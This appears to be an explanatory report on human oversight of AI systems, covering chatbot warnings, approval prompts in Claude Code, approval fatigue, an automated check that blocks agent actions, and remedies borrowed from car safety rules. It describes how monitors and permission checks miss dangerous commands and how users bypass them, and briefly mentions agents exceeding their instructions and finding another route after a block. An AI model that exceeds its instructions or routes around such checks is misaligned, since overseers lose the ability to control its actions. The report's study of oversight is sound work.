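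Users also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often while the warnings were visible, with the average falling from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. The study had no separate control group, so different tasks in the second week could explain the drop. But one participant said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That would be a mistake, because in 25 of 100 cases in an earlier test, the checker disagreed with the researchers about whether a conversation contained a problem. A driver would make the same mistake by trusting a drowsiness warning to catch every lapse.

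In the study by Elangovan and colleagues, the tool flagged 44% of replies in the second week, a high rate for any warning system. Participants were also paid a bonus for rating the flags, so ordinary users would probably give the flags less attention. Participants found warnings about medical or legal advice helpful 80% of the time, but warnings that a chatbot was presenting itself as human-like only 42% of the time. A law that required fewer warnings could start by requiring those about medical and legal advice.

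### Approving an agent's next action

An approval request is in principle a stronger safeguard than a warning, because the agent can't proceed until the person agrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

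That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. To measure how well people supervise, a tester has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how people respond to approval requests with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with an obviously dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

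Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, who caught 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

Experienced users give agents more freedom. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new, and in more than 40% after 750 sessions. Their rate of interrupting the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*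 (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing a default they never wanted.

Others have stopped reviewing. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents.

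Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code won't necessarily reveal a harmful action, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

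Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than developers who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so knowing about the risk may not have caused the carelessness. But the finding gives little reason to think that telling people about incidents will make them careful.

Human supervision can still work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But some missed actions because they had to watch the agent's plan and the web page at the same time.

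### How a prompt becomes routine

Suppose one approval request in 500 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. A user would then spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous request they find, almost all of it on harmless ones. A user with a deadline will soon start approving requests without reading them, and usually nothing bad will happen.

A chatbot's disclaimer becomes routine even faster, because the user doesn't have to do anything to dismiss it. As with the unnecessary alarms in Kaß's simulator, people learn that ignoring it rarely has bad consequences for them.

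Approving requests without reading them produces a misleading record. If a developer approves 200 actions in a day this way, the log shows 200 human decisions. An inspector checking for human oversight under the EU's AI Act could find a working stop button and a complete log, even though nobody had supervised the agent.

A user's record of past approvals can also mislead software. Some proposed systems would use it to learn which actions to allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure instead of trust. A system that learned from those approvals would permanently allow actions that the user had approved out of habit.

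Activity isn't good evidence of supervision either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but not in ways that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same whether they found many defects in a task or few.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring whether people detect problems and intervene well, instead of checking that an approval button exists. A regulator could require companies to repeat Anthropic's experiment with harmless test requests and publish the share of those requests that users refuse.

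### Which remedies have been tried

The car rules suggest several ways to keep a warning from becoming routine, but companies and researchers have tried only some of them with AI users.

| Remedy | Version in cars | Evidence with AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts, kept for serious cases | No alert for short looks away | Companies use it and have measured the fall in prompts |
| Stronger action if the person doesn't respond | Under Euro NCAP's protocol, the car slows down and stops | Borrowed from cars; agents have a related rule for repeated blocks |
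| Safeguard returns each session | EU warnings return at each start | Borrowed from cars; no published trial |
| Check that the person has understood | None in the EU warnings | Researchers have tested it for AI advice, with mixed results |

The best evidence is for reducing the number of prompts. One method is a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent works without affecting anything outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A session with 50 prompts would then have eight. If Anthropic's testers are typical, users would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands, up from 5%.

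The other method is to let software decide first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

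If an agent attempted 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the full check would stop about eight of the ten and wrongly block about four harmless actions. People as attentive as Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. A false block does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be as high as 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

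People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are at least reading it. A law could therefore require an AI to get approval for its plan, and again before any later step that nobody can undo.

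When a user doesn't respond, an agent's safest option is usually to wait, which a car on a motorway can't do. Claude Code hands control back to the user after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That rule depends on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't help if the user then approves everything.

A safeguard that turns back on by default each session would be more useful if it were an automated check than if it were a prompt for every action. Users would go back to approving the prompts without reading them, whereas an automated check would add protection and interrupt them less often.

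Checks of understanding are harder to design well. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists designs that make people answer a question before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), earlier studies found that forcing people to think in this way made them rely less on AI when it was wrong, but did not make them better at judging when to rely on it. Such checks also take time, so a law should require them only for rare decisions. Asking a user to type the name of the database they are about to delete is reasonable once a month, but would become routine if it happened every hour.

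### The careless user and the determined user

A careless user would agree with the safeguard if they noticed what was happening. A developer who approves deleting the wrong files doesn't want to lose them, and a patient who trusts an invented drug dose wants the right one. A specific, well-timed warning can help both. A mandate can require the company to turn that warning on by default and not show it among hundreds of others, where users would likely miss it.

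Determined users have understood the warning and want to carry on, so they learn nothing from another reminder. Some intend harm, but others are lonely people who have chosen to talk to a machine, or developers who think the checks waste their time. A lockout can stop them on a product the law covers, but they can switch to one without the safeguard.

Suppose 100 people ask an image generator for a prohibited picture, 80 on impulse and 20 with firm intent, and the generator blocks them all. If the 80 give up and the 20 get the picture elsewhere, the law has prevented 80 pictures, although the company's records show 100 blocks. That can still be worthwhile. Applying the law to every company that serves the market would leave the 20 with fewer alternatives.

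A badly designed safeguard can also lead users who were merely careless to bypass it deliberately. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it had adopted the automated check because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This is a customer's account in a company announcement, but American drivers reacted to the seat-belt interlock in much the same way. A mandate for more prompts may therefore reduce the number of people who are supervised.

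At work, the law can reach some determined users through their employer. Anthropic lets administrators set the permission mode for a whole organisation, so an employer could stop staff from turning off the checks in that product. The employer could also control which other agents have access to its systems. Nobody has that kind of control over a person talking to a companion chatbot at home. If that person finds the reminders hurtful, they can switch to a companion that doesn't give any, and may lose the crisis referral too.
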